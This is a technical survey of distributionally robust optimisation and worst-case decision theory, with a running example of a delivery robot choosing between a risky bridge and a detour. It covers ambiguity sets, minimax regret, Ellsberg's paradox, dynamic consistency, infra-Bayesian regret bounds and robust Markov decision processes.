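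The Wasserstein distance is the usual choice for including new outcomes. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The designer has to define the distance between any two outcomes. If it is the difference in delay, moving 3% of the probability from "no delay" to "100 minutes" produces a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of 3 minutes from the original.

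Designers need to choose a Wasserstein ball that suits the loss function. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the outcome is always 0 and the loss is the square of the outcome. Even the smallest ball around this distribution includes distributions that place a tiny probability on outcomes very far from 0. Their expected loss can be arbitrarily large, so the worst case is infinite. Computation was also once an obstacle, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that many such problems reduce to convex programs, which standard software solves efficiently.

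Moment-based sets, such as Scarf's, contain every distribution with a given mean, variance or other summary. Very different distributions can share these summaries, so the set does not shrink to the true distribution however much data the designer collects. The set also protects only against errors in features of the distribution that it does not fix. If it fixes the mean delay on the bridge at 1 minute, crossing has an expected loss of 1 under every distribution in the set, so the agent never takes the detour.

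A group-based set is a list of environments, such as dry, wet and icy days, usually with all their mixtures. Since the expected loss of a mixture is an average over its groups, the worst case is always one of the groups. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) studies a version in which every environment reweights the training distribution. Icy days may then be much more common than in training, but the training data must include some.

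The table gives the highest crash probability that each kind of set allows, if the only possible outcomes on the bridge are no delay and a 100-minute crash.

| Ambiguity set | Nominal probability 0% | Nominal probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, radius 0.1 | 0% | 8.1% |
| KL divergence with arguments swapped, radius 0.1 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Total variation (unrestricted), radius 0.1 | 10% | 11% |
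| Wasserstein, radius 0.1 minutes | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Mean delay fixed at its nominal value | 0% | 1% |
| List of groups | highest rate in any group | highest rate in any group |

A radius of 0.1 means something different in each row, so the table is not a ranking of the sets by caution. For instance, a Wasserstein radius of 7 minutes would allow the crash probability to rise from a nominal 1% to 8%.

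### A radius for sampling error

When the agent will act in the environment that produced its data, the only error in the nominal distribution comes from having a finite sample. Statistics can then supply the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn put a Wasserstein ball around N independent observations of m uncertain quantities. For large enough N, their radius is

$$\eta_N=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}},$$

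where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on how heavy the tails of the true distribution are. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) With probability at least 1 − β, the ball contains the true distribution. When it does, the true expected loss of the robust decision can't exceed the worst-case loss that the optimiser computed. The designer therefore gets, along with the decision, an upper limit on its expected loss that holds with known confidence. The result requires extreme outcomes to be exponentially rare.

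Halving the radius takes 4 times as much data with one uncertain quantity and 1,024 times as much with ten. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider this radius too cautious for practical use, because the constants are loose and the limit on the loss can hold even when the true distribution is outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by testing decisions on held-out data. Later work has reduced the dependence on m, and for linear models a radius proportional to 1/√N is enough.

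In an earlier paper, *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016), Duchi and Namkoong showed what a small radius does to the choice of decision. They used the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared change in the relative weight of each observation. With n observations and a radius of ρ/n, the worst-case loss is

$$\text{average loss}+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,s^2}{n}},$$

where s² is the variance of the loss in the sample. The reason is that, for a given total squared change, the average loss rises fastest if each observation's weight changes in proportion to how far its loss is from the average. The formula is exact unless this would make some weight negative, in which case it slightly overstates the worst case.

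Robust optimisation with a small radius therefore penalises variable losses. Suppose the robot has recorded 100 crossings with one crash, and the designer sets ρ = 3. The average loss is 1, the standard deviation is 9.95 and the worst-case loss is 3.4, so the robot takes the detour. After 10,000 crossings with 100 crashes, the average is still 1, but the worst-case loss is only 1.24, so the robot takes the bridge. The robust problem is convex whenever the original loss is, whereas adding a variance penalty directly usually makes the problem non-convex and hard to solve.

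Duchi and Namkoong found that the penalty makes estimates somewhat worse than ordinary averaging does in some classical estimation problems, where the designer has the right type of model.

### A radius for a change of environment

All 10,000 of those crossings could have been on dry days. By then the radius has shrunk to 0.0003, but an icy bridge with a 5% crash rate is about 0.08 away by the same measure, so it lies far outside the set. More dry data would shrink the radius further. In their 2018 paper, Duchi and Namkoong distinguish a radius that covers sampling error, which should shrink as data accumulates, from one that covers a change of environment, which should stay fixed.

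A fixed radius makes learning slower. Duchi and Namkoong studied a family of divergences with a parameter k > 1, where k = 2 is χ² and values near 1 are close to KL. For χ², the gap between the learned decision's worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n. For k = 1.25 the rate is about n^{−1/5}, so halving the gap takes around 32 times as much data instead of 4. When k is this small, the worst case depends heavily on rare, large losses, and a sample contains few of those, so no other method can do much better in general.

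Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, give bounds for an environment that really has changed. Let d be the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment environments, and let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the outcome. With high probability, the regret of an ordinary decision in the deployment environment is at most

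$$L\,d+(J_S-J_T)+\text{sampling error},$$

where J_S and J_T are the lowest expected losses achievable in training and in deployment. For the robust decision with radius η, the bound is

$$L\,\max(d-\eta,\,0)+\Lambda_\eta+(J_S-J_T)+\text{sampling error}.$$

The first term disappears once the ball includes the deployment environment. The new term Λ_η represents the performance given up for protection. For the decision that is best in training, it is the difference between the worst-case loss over the ball and the average loss in training, so it grows with the radius. Earlier bounds did not show this trade-off because they either assumed no change of environment or covered only the worst environment in the ball.

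A better bound does not necessarily mean a better decision, as an example from Li and colleagues illustrates. The agent picks a number x between 0 and 1, and its loss is |1 − xz|. In training, z is always 1, so ordinary learning picks x = 1 and has no loss. If z becomes 3 in deployment, its loss is 2. The robust method also picks x = 1 at every radius below 1, so it has the same loss. At any radius above 1, it picks x = 0, which has a loss of 1 whatever z is.

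An alternative called robust satisficing does better on this example. The designer sets how much extra loss is tolerable in training, and the method then makes the loss grow as slowly as possible with distance from the training data. With a tolerance of 0.6, it picks x = 0.4, which has a loss of 0.6 if nothing changes and 0.2 if z becomes 3. Li and colleagues compare the bounds for the two methods and favour DRO when the designer knows the size of the change but not its direction, and satisficing when the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

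Either way, the designer has to know something about the change in advance. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to set the radius from training data alone. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of radius an open question. As a rule of thumb, they suggest dividing the data into deliberately dissimilar groups and seeing which radius does well across them. The robot's designer could train on dry days and test on wet ones. This is reasonable if ice differs from rain roughly as rain differs from dry weather, but the designer can't confirm that from the data.

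### Minimising regret instead of loss

A large set can also include environments in which every decision does badly. The worst-case objective then concentrates on those environments, even though the choice hardly matters there. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two environments, in which the task is to predict a quantity under squared-error loss. The quantity is always 0.1 in the quiet environment, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the noisy one. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

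Predicting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.04 in the quiet environment and 0.29 in the noisy one. Predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26, in the same order. DRO selects 0.6 because 0.26 is the smaller maximum. But 0.25 of the loss in the noisy environment comes from unavoidable randomness, and choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the loss there by 0.03 while raising it by 0.21 in the quiet environment.

Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret instead, which they call minimax regret optimisation:

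$$\min_x\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\Big\{\mathbb E_p[\ell(x,z)]-\min_{x'}\mathbb E_p[\ell(x',z)]\Big\}.$$

This selects 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03.

Under minimax regret, the robot is also less cautious about the bridge. With a KL radius between about 0.01 and 0.1, the set includes environments in which the bridge never causes a crash, where the detour has a regret of 3. The bridge's largest regret is its worst-case loss minus 3. The robot should therefore switch to the detour only when the worst crash probability passes 6%, at a radius of about 0.059 instead of 0.013.

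Minimax regret can also make a worse choice than DRO. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, the first decision loses 0.5 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. The second decision loses slightly more than 0.5 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, and a third loses 0 and 1. The lowest achievable losses in the two environments are therefore 0 and 0.4. Minimax regret picks the first decision because its largest regret is 0.5, while the second decision's is slightly more. DRO picks the second, which Agarwal and Zhang agree is arguably the better choice.

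The method also has a finite-sample guarantee. With n observations, the largest regret of the learned decision exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most an amount proportional to B/√n, where B is the largest factor by which any environment in the set multiplies the probability of a training outcome. If icy days are 1% of the data and the set includes a winter in which every day is icy, B is 100. The method must also find the best decision for every environment in the set, so the computation it needs grows with the number of environments.

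### The premise behind the guarantees

The upper limits on loss and regret all hold because a quantity in one member of a set cannot exceed its maximum over the set. They apply to the agent only if its real environment is in the set. The sample-size results make this probable, but only when deployment follows the training distribution. Li and colleagues' bound still holds when the real environment is outside the set, but it gets worse with every unit of distance, and the designer usually doesn't know the distance.

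Even when the real environment is in the set, the theorems limit how badly the robust decision can do, but they don't guarantee that it will do better than the ordinary one. If the nominal model of the bridge is right, the detour still has a regret of 2. The guarantee of a 3-minute delay also depends on assumptions the designer may not have recognized. It holds for any crash rate on the bridge, but not if the detour floods, because the set includes only environments where the detour is open.

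## Arguments for and against planning for the worst case

A designer can accept all of these theorems and still prefer the average-case objective, because a limit on the worst loss is useful only to someone who cares about the worst loss. Decision theorists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether a rational agent should care about it.

### Ellsberg's urn

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the worst-case objective as a general rule for people who don't know the true state of the world and have no probabilities for it. For rewards, this means maximising the minimum, so it is often called the maximin rule.

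Leonard Savage defended the average-case objective in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and here it is the loss with its sign reversed. The disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result whenever some event occurs, that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two routes are equally slow in rain, a robot choosing between them should ignore how slow they are in rain.

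Daniel Ellsberg described a case in 1961 where many people break this principle. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Most people would rather win 10 if the ball is black than if it is red. But they would also rather win 10 if it is red or yellow than if it is black or yellow.

No single probability distribution explains both choices. The first implies P(black) > P(red). The second implies P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), and therefore P(red) > P(black). The second pair of bets adds a prize of 10 on yellow to both bets in the first pair, and under the sure-thing principle this shared prize should not affect the choice.

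The maximin rule does explain both choices. Suppose the agent takes seriously any number of red balls from 15 to 45.

| Bet | Expected prize with 15 red balls | Expected prize with 45 red balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 1.67 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Black or yellow | 8.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The agent picks black over red because there may be too few red balls, and picks "red or yellow" over "black or yellow" because there may be too many red balls.

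### A set of probabilities, or a price for changing them

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1989 which axioms lead an agent to plan for the worst case. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) lists the axioms in a setting where options can include lotteries with known odds, such as coin tosses. Under the independence axiom of the standard theory for that setting, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to one between g and h, for every option h. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when h has the same result in every state. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either.

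The urn example shows why someone might weaken independence. A bet on red and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case expected prize of 1.67. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to hold, its chance of winning is one third whatever the proportion of red to yellow, so the expected prize is 3.33. The coin toss hedges against the unknown proportion, but under full independence it would be worth no more than either bet alone. Mixing a bet with an option that has the same result in every state gives no hedge, so Gilboa and Schmeidler could keep independence for those mixtures.

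The other axioms are less controversial. For instance, an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. An agent satisfies the whole list exactly when it ranks options by

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\mathbb E_p[u(f)],$$

where u is utility and C is a closed, convex set of distributions. This is the DRO objective with the signs reversed. If full independence holds, C contains only one distribution and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. The theorem doesn't tell anyone which set to use. C is whatever set fits the agent's choices, and two agents with very different sets can both satisfy the axioms.

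The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control theory from engineering to problems such as monetary policy. One version of their method puts a hard KL limit around a reference model. Another lets an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, choose any model, but charges it a price θ for every nat of divergence. In terms of losses, an option's value is then

$$\max_p\big\{\mathbb E_p[\ell]-\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big\}=\theta\ln\mathbb E_{\bar p}[e^{\ell/\theta}],$$

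which follows from the same identity as the formula for the KL ball. At a price of 46 minutes per nat, nature again raises the bridge's crash probability to 8.05%. It pays 4.6 for doing so, which leaves the bridge with a value of 3.45. The robot takes the detour, as it does at any price below about 51.

The two versions can lead to different decisions when the stakes change. Suppose the losses halve, to 50 minutes for a crash and 1.5 for the detour. With a hard limit of 0.1 nats, every expected loss also halves, so the robot still takes the detour. With a fixed penalty of 46 per nat, the bridge's value falls to 0.9 minutes, below the detour's 1.5, so the robot crosses. This happens because distorting the odds now adds less to the expected loss, while the penalty for doing so stays the same. The penalty version therefore violates even Gilboa and Schmeidler's weakened independence axiom. A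 designer who uses it should check that the penalty suits the size of the losses.

### Is the set arbitrary, and is the rule too cautious?

One objection to worst-case planning is that its answer depends on a set of probability distributions that nobody can fully justify. But average-case planning depends on a single distribution that may be just as hard to justify. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), two prominent critics of worst-case models, concede part of this in *Rejoinder*, where they accept that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

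The exact set also matters less than one might expect. Ellsberg's choices follow from any set that includes both an urn with fewer than 30 red balls and one with more than 30. The robot's choice depends only on whether the set allows a crash probability above 3%. This reply is weaker when the best estimate is close to a threshold, or when a long task has many thresholds.

The maximin rule is too cautious if the set is too large. A 2003 study by Gaskett, cited in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), found that preparing for the worst possible return did more harm than good. With a small set, the rule is only mildly cautious. If the urn held between 29 and 31 red balls, the worst case for a bet on red would be 3.22, so the agent would give up only 0.11 to bet on black instead.

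Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, explain Ellsberg's choices differently. In ordinary life, somebody who offers a bet may have rigged it, so people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds. They then apply the habit to an urn that nobody can rig. On this view, worst-case planning is right against an opponent, such as the programs that learned to beat KataGo, but a mistake against a natural hazard such as ice. The argument seems strong as an explanation of people's choices. It is weaker as advice to a designer, who may have no good estimate of how often the bridge is icy even if nobody is trying to wreck the robot.

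Minimising regret is often less cautious, but its choice between two decisions can depend on whether a third is available. In Agarwal and Zhang's example with three decisions, minimax regret picks the first, but switches to the second if the third becomes unavailable. Most theories of rational choice forbid this. Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately break such consistency conditions.

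### Plans that the agent later rejects

The most serious objection is that a worst-case planner may not carry out its own plans. Suppose a ball is drawn from a set of 90, of which 30 are black, between 15 and 45 are red, and the rest are yellow. The agent wins 10 if the ball is yellow or matches the color it chooses, and it will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. Beforehand, the best plan is to choose red, which has a worst-case expected payoff of 6.67, against 5 for black. If the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black is between 40% and 67%, and that of red is between 33% and 60%. Black now has the better worst case, 4 against 3.33, so the agent abandons its plan. It switches because yellow balls can no longer make up for a shortage of red ones.

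Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider the possible responses and find them all embarrassing. An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind will pay a small fee to keep the option of red, and then choose black. It has then paid for "black or yellow", which it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresees the change will refuse free information, and in this example would pay up to 1.67 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

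An agent could also force itself to follow its original plan, but then money it has already spent can affect its later choices. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent first makes an investment, which raises the prize for yellow to 10. If the investment costs 3, the best plan is to invest and choose red (6.67 − 3 = 3.67, against 3.33 for black without investing). If it costs 4, the best plan is to keep the money and choose black. If the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow, it picks red in the first case and black in the second, even though the investment no longer affects which is better.

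In a reply, Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, argues that these are trade-offs which anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices has to make. An agent would like three things:

- freedom to have any attitude to unknown odds;
- consequentialism, which means that only what can still happen affects its choices;
- dynamic consistency, which means that it carries out its plans.

An agent can fully have any two of three things: the freedom to be averse to ambiguity, plans it will still want to follow later, and choices that depend only on what can still happen. Savage's agent gives up the first. One view is that an ambiguity-averse agent refuses information to commit itself to a plan, much as a smoker might flush away cigarettes. If it could bind itself to the plan, information would never hurt, because the plan could ignore it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison, since a smoker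 cannot reason away a craving but an agent can revise its model of an urn. Siniscalchi answers that someone who has reconsidered and still has the same preferences has no reason to be ashamed of them.

If the designer of an artificial agent chooses a whole policy before deployment and the agent just follows it, the agent is already committed to its plan. The problem arises for agents that replan as they go. It also affects how designers compute policies, because the usual method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step and assumes that later choices will agree with the original plan.

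Epstein and Schneider restore consistency by enlarging the set until it has a property called rectangularity. Roughly, one urn may determine whether the ball is yellow and a different urn whether it is red or black. In this example the probability of black can then range from 20% to 56%, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. The worst case for "red or yellow" falls to 4.44, below the 5 for "black or yellow", which reverses Ellsberg's choice. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is a doubtful requirement here, but find it natural in many economic models, where uncertainty is about what happens at the next step. They also show that Hansen and Sargent's hard-limit version is consistent only in comparisons with one reference plan, usually the optimal one.

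Another reply is that the agent was never inconsistent. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, points out that people plan only for the news they expect. Someone who did not know what she would learn about the ball never had a plan for hearing "not yellow", so she cannot have broken one. Hill also proves that if she did expect exactly that news, consistency requires the equivalent of a rectangular set. This reply is less useful to engineers, because they usually specify what an agent will observe and when.

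Planning step by step also limits the attitudes to ambiguity an agent can have. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard monotonicity condition, an agent that plans this way must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that its caution does not change as it gets richer.

### Averaging over possible environments

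The Bayesian alternative optimizes average performance across the possible environments, weighting each by its prior probability. Suppose the crash rate is 0.56% on a dry bridge and 5% on an icy one. The Bayesian robot takes the bridge unless it assigns ice a probability above 55%. A worst-case planner with both conditions in its uncertainty set always takes the detour, even if the bridge is icy only one day in a thousand. If the designer has good records of how often the bridge is icy, the Bayesian choice is clearly better on average.

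Averaging also works well when the agent can learn. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true model has a positive prior probability, then with probability 1 the most probable models that together make up any fixed share of the agent's beliefs eventually all make the same predictions as the truth. After enough data it hardly matters whether the agent averages over those models or plans for the worst of them. But this result covers only predictions about what the agent actually observes, so a robot that never takes the bridge may never learn how often it would crash there. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the models take to agree.

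A prior over environments is enough if it gives reasonable weight to an environment close to the real one, and the agent either has good evidence for those weights or can safely learn from its mistakes. It is also enough when every prior the designer finds plausible recommends the same action. It is a poor basis for a single irreversible decision if a small change in the prior would change that decision.

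Some models combine the two approaches. The smooth ambiguity model uses a prior over environments but penalises options whose expected results vary between environments. An agent using this model can still abandon its earlier plans. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) found that preventing this requires a condition similar to rectangularity.

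### Agents with no complete model of the world

A Bayesian agent may have no correct hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that this is normal in the physical world, which is far too complex for an agent to describe exactly. Their paper belongs to a wider theory they call infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be deliberately incomplete. Such a hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution. For example, a household robot's hypothesis might give precise probabilities for its own movements and only a broad set for what people will do. The actual distribution can be a different member of the set each time and can depend on what the agent did earlier. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set it assigns, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

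Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best result that a true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the only true hypothesis is "the crash rate never exceeds 8%". The best guarantee is the detour's loss of 3, so a robot that always takes the detour has no regret, even if the bridge is perfectly safe. If the robot also has the true hypothesis "the crash rate never exceeds 1%", the bridge guarantees an expected loss of at most 1, and an agent with low regret must eventually do about that well.

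The agent predicts using something like a betting market. Each hypothesis bets against the current predictions when they fall outside its set, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A true hypothesis would profit from repeated errors, but it cannot win more than the total wealth, so the errors must be limited. If the largest possible error in one round is 1, then with a million hypotheses the total error stays below about 19 with 99% confidence, however many rounds there are. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The agent then picks actions that either do well under the hypotheses it cannot yet rule out or help to distinguish between them.

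For T repeated episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the total regret grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{H^2S^3AT},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming a limit on the total reward per episode. The best earlier bound grew as T^{2/3}, so halving the average regret took eight times as many episodes, and now it takes four. The bound is still loose for small T. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, it is no better than the trivial limit of 1 per episode until about 400,000 episodes, if the constant is 1.

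The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match it. The agent also has no guarantee of coming close to the best result possible in hindsight. Earlier work had shown that in some problems of this kind, regret measured against that result must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. At least one of the agent's hypotheses must also be true. Including a hypothesis that allows anything would meet this requirement, but such a hypothesis guarantees almost nothing.

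Cohen and Hutter instead assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is correct. They make this plausible by allowing an enormous number of hypotheses, possibly every environment that a computer program can simulate. Their agent ranks the hypotheses by how probable they are given its experience, and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then plans for the worst hypothesis it has kept. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can let a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it thinks the mentor might do much better.

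In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with a high enough β, it is unlikely ever to be the first to cause any given event, even if nobody can define that event in advance. For every event that is simple enough to detect, the agent's hypotheses include a twin of the true model, in which everything is identical until the event happens and all rewards are zero afterwards. No experience can refute the twin before the event. While the twin is among the models the agent keeps, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor. If w is the prior probability of the twin, the chance that this protection ever fails is at most

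$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}.$$

If the agent assigns the true model a probability w of one in a billion, 99% safety requires it to ignore no more than one part in 100 billion of its beliefs. Letting the mentor act for a while first loosens this requirement by making the true model more probable. The same argument applies to good events that have never happened, so the agent avoids unprecedented successes too. It can still beat the mentor by choosing the mentor's better actions more often, but nothing guarantees that it will find a much better policy. The performance guarantee holds only in the limit, and the agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models.

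### What the axioms leave open

Axiomatic arguments can prove that certain preferences conflict. Someone who endorses Ellsberg's choices has to give up the sure-thing principle, and someone who wants both consequentialism and dynamic consistency has to restrict the set of distributions under consideration. Choosing which preference to give up requires judgement, and for an engineer the choice depends partly on practical matters, such as whether the agent will replan after deployment.

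The size of the set, the penalty on divergence and the loss assigned to a crash are also matters of judgement, which evidence can inform but the axioms cannot.

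## Mathematical guarantees for sequences of decisions

Most agents make many decisions in a row, and each decision affects which situations they face later. The guarantees for a single decision extend to this case if the designer makes one more assumption, about how model errors at different steps can combine. This assumption makes the problem solvable but can make the agent much more cautious.

### The robust Bellman equation

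A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions and losses as an ordinary one, but a set of transition models instead of one. A policy's loss is its expected total loss under the worst model in the set. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) credits the basic theory to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

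Let V(s) be the smallest worst-case loss the agent can achieve from state s onwards, and let ℓ(s, a) be the immediate loss from action a. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big\{\ell(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\},$$

where 𝒫_{s,a} is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the maximum. (Most papers use rewards, so their equation has the maximum and minimum the other way round.)

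Suppose the delivery robot has to cross the river ten times, choosing between the bridge and the detour each time, and a crash ends the run. The run has at most ten crossings, so we can set γ = 1 and work backwards from the last one. At each crossing, the ambiguity set allows 0.1 nats of KL divergence, so the worst-case chance of a crash is again 8.05%.

At the last crossing, the bridge has a worst-case loss of 8.05 and the detour a loss of 3, so V = 3. With two crossings left, a safe trip over the bridge is followed by a further loss of 3, while a crash costs 100. Nature, the imaginary opponent that picks the model, therefore makes the crash as likely as the set allows. The bridge then has a worst-case loss of 0.0805 × 100 + 0.9195 × 3 = 10.8, and the detour has 3 + 3 = 6, so V = 6. The detour also has the lower worst-case loss at every earlier crossing, so with ten left the robot takes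 it every time, for a total loss of 30. An ordinary planner that uses the 1% estimate takes the bridge every time, with an expected loss of 9.6 under that estimate.

For a task without a last step, the algorithm starts with any guess for V and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. Chen and colleagues note that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary planning. When γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its original size. Each update requires a search for the worst distribution, but the duality formula for a single decision reduces this to a search over one number. The result is a single deterministic policy with the best worst case from every starting state.

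### Rectangularity

The calculation treated each crossing separately. This works because the set is rectangular, which means that the choice of distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. The designer can therefore find the worst case at one step without knowing the distributions at the others. Epstein and Schneider used the same property to make a worst-case planner keep to its plans.

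If the set is not rectangular, the steps are linked and the backward calculation can fail. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that the general problem is then NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is still tractable under a somewhat looser condition, where nature chooses separately for each state but can link its choices for different actions in the same state.

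The ten crossings show how much the assumption can matter. Under the nominal model, a robot that always takes the bridge has a 9.6% chance of crashing at some point. With a budget of 0.1 nats at every crossing, the worst case is

$$1-(1-0.0805)^{10}\approx 57\%.$$

Now suppose that nature has a single budget of 0.1 nats for the whole journey. The journey's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each crossing, weighted by the chance that the robot gets that far. Nature maximizes the crash probability by spreading the budget across the crossings, which raises the probability to between 2.6% and 3.1% at each crossing and to about 25% overall. Using the whole budget on one crossing would raise the overall probability to only 16%. Always taking the bridge has a worst-case loss of 57 when each crossing has its own budget and 25 when the journey has a single budget. Always taking the detours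 has a loss of 30, so the robot takes the detours in the first case and the bridge in the second.

The larger figure is not necessarily too cautious. If the bridge is icy all day and each crossing has a 5% crash risk, the total risk is 40%. The set with a budget for each crossing includes such a day, because ice uses only 0.04 nats per crossing. The set with a single budget of 0.1 nats excludes it, because ice uses 0.33 nats over the whole journey. A designer who worries only about ice could reduce the budget for each crossing to 0.04 nats, and the worst case would then equal the true icy-day risk of 40%.

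Rectangularity is too conservative when a hazard can occur only once. If the ten crossings are on different days and only one of those days can be icy, the true risk is about 13%. But a rectangular set that allows ice on any of the days has to allow it on all of them, so the robot still plans for 40%. A rectangular set can also combine hazards that never occur together. Suppose the route includes a bridge that ices over in cold weather and a ford that floods when the snow melts. A rectangular set that includes both hazards also includes a journey on which the robot meets both, though no actual day has that weather.

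### How much data a robust policy needs

Researchers have compared how much data robust and ordinary learning need, mostly assuming a simulator that can start in any state and try any action. They call this simulator a generative model, a term that means something else in free-energy methods. The learner estimates its nominal model from observed frequencies, as in ordinary learning, then puts an ambiguity set around it and solves the robust Bellman equation. It aims for a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable.

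With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary learning needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. An early analysis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021), found that larger amounts were enough for three kinds of robust learning, but left open whether learners really needed so much. For KL divergence, its bound contained the factor e^{1/(1−γ)}, which is about 10⁴³ for an effective horizon of 100 steps.

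*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that whether robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning depends on the distance that defines the uncertainty set. With total variation, robust learning never needs more data and can need less. With χ² divergence, it often needs more. For KL divergence, the tightest general bounds come from *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). These bounds depend on p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model.

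The table gives the data requirement as a multiple of the ordinary one. The last column is for an effective horizon of 100, a radius of 0.1 and p_min = 0.01. The numbers are only a rough guide, because the formulas omit constants and equal radii are not comparable across distances.

| Ambiguity set | Data needed, relative to ordinary learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | (1−γ) / max{1−γ, η} | one tenth |
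| χ² divergence | between 1 + η/(1−γ) and 1 + max{√η, η}/(1−γ) | 11 to 33 times |
| KL divergence, 1−γ ≤ η < 1 | between max{1, ηe^η/(1−γ), η²(1−γ)/p_min} and 1 + min{e^{η/p_min}, √η/p_min, 1/p_min} + √η/(1−γ) | 11 to 64 times |

A robust policy can be easier to learn than an ordinary one. With total variation, nature can move up to η of the probability to the worst state at every step, so the advantage of being in a good state lasts only about 1/η steps. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the worst-case values of two states can't differ by more than 1/η. In the example, they differ by at most 10 units of reward, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Values in a narrower range take fewer samples to estimate. However, the target is also easier in a sense, because an error of one unit is a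 tenth of the robust range but only a hundredth of the ordinary one.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the distances to how errors in the nominal model affect the worst case. A total variation ball has nearly the same shape wherever its centre is, so a small error in the model causes a similarly small error in the worst case. The shape of a χ² ball depends heavily on its centre, and KL balls are sensitive in the same way. If the true crash rate is 1% but the sample contains no crashes, the worst-case crash rate in a KL ball of radius 0.1 nats falls from 8% to zero, while under unrestricted total variation it falls from 11% to 10%.

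The amount of data needed also depends on the radius. Wang and colleagues show that KL robustness requires no extra data if the radius is below both (1−γ)² and p_min. In the example, this means a radius below 0.0001 nats, which is too small to change many decisions. If the radius is at least ln(1/p_min), or 4.6 nats here, the worst-case distribution can put all its probability on any possible next state. The learner then only has to find out which transitions are possible, not their exact probabilities. This takes about SA/p_min samples for any ε.

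### Learning from the training environment alone

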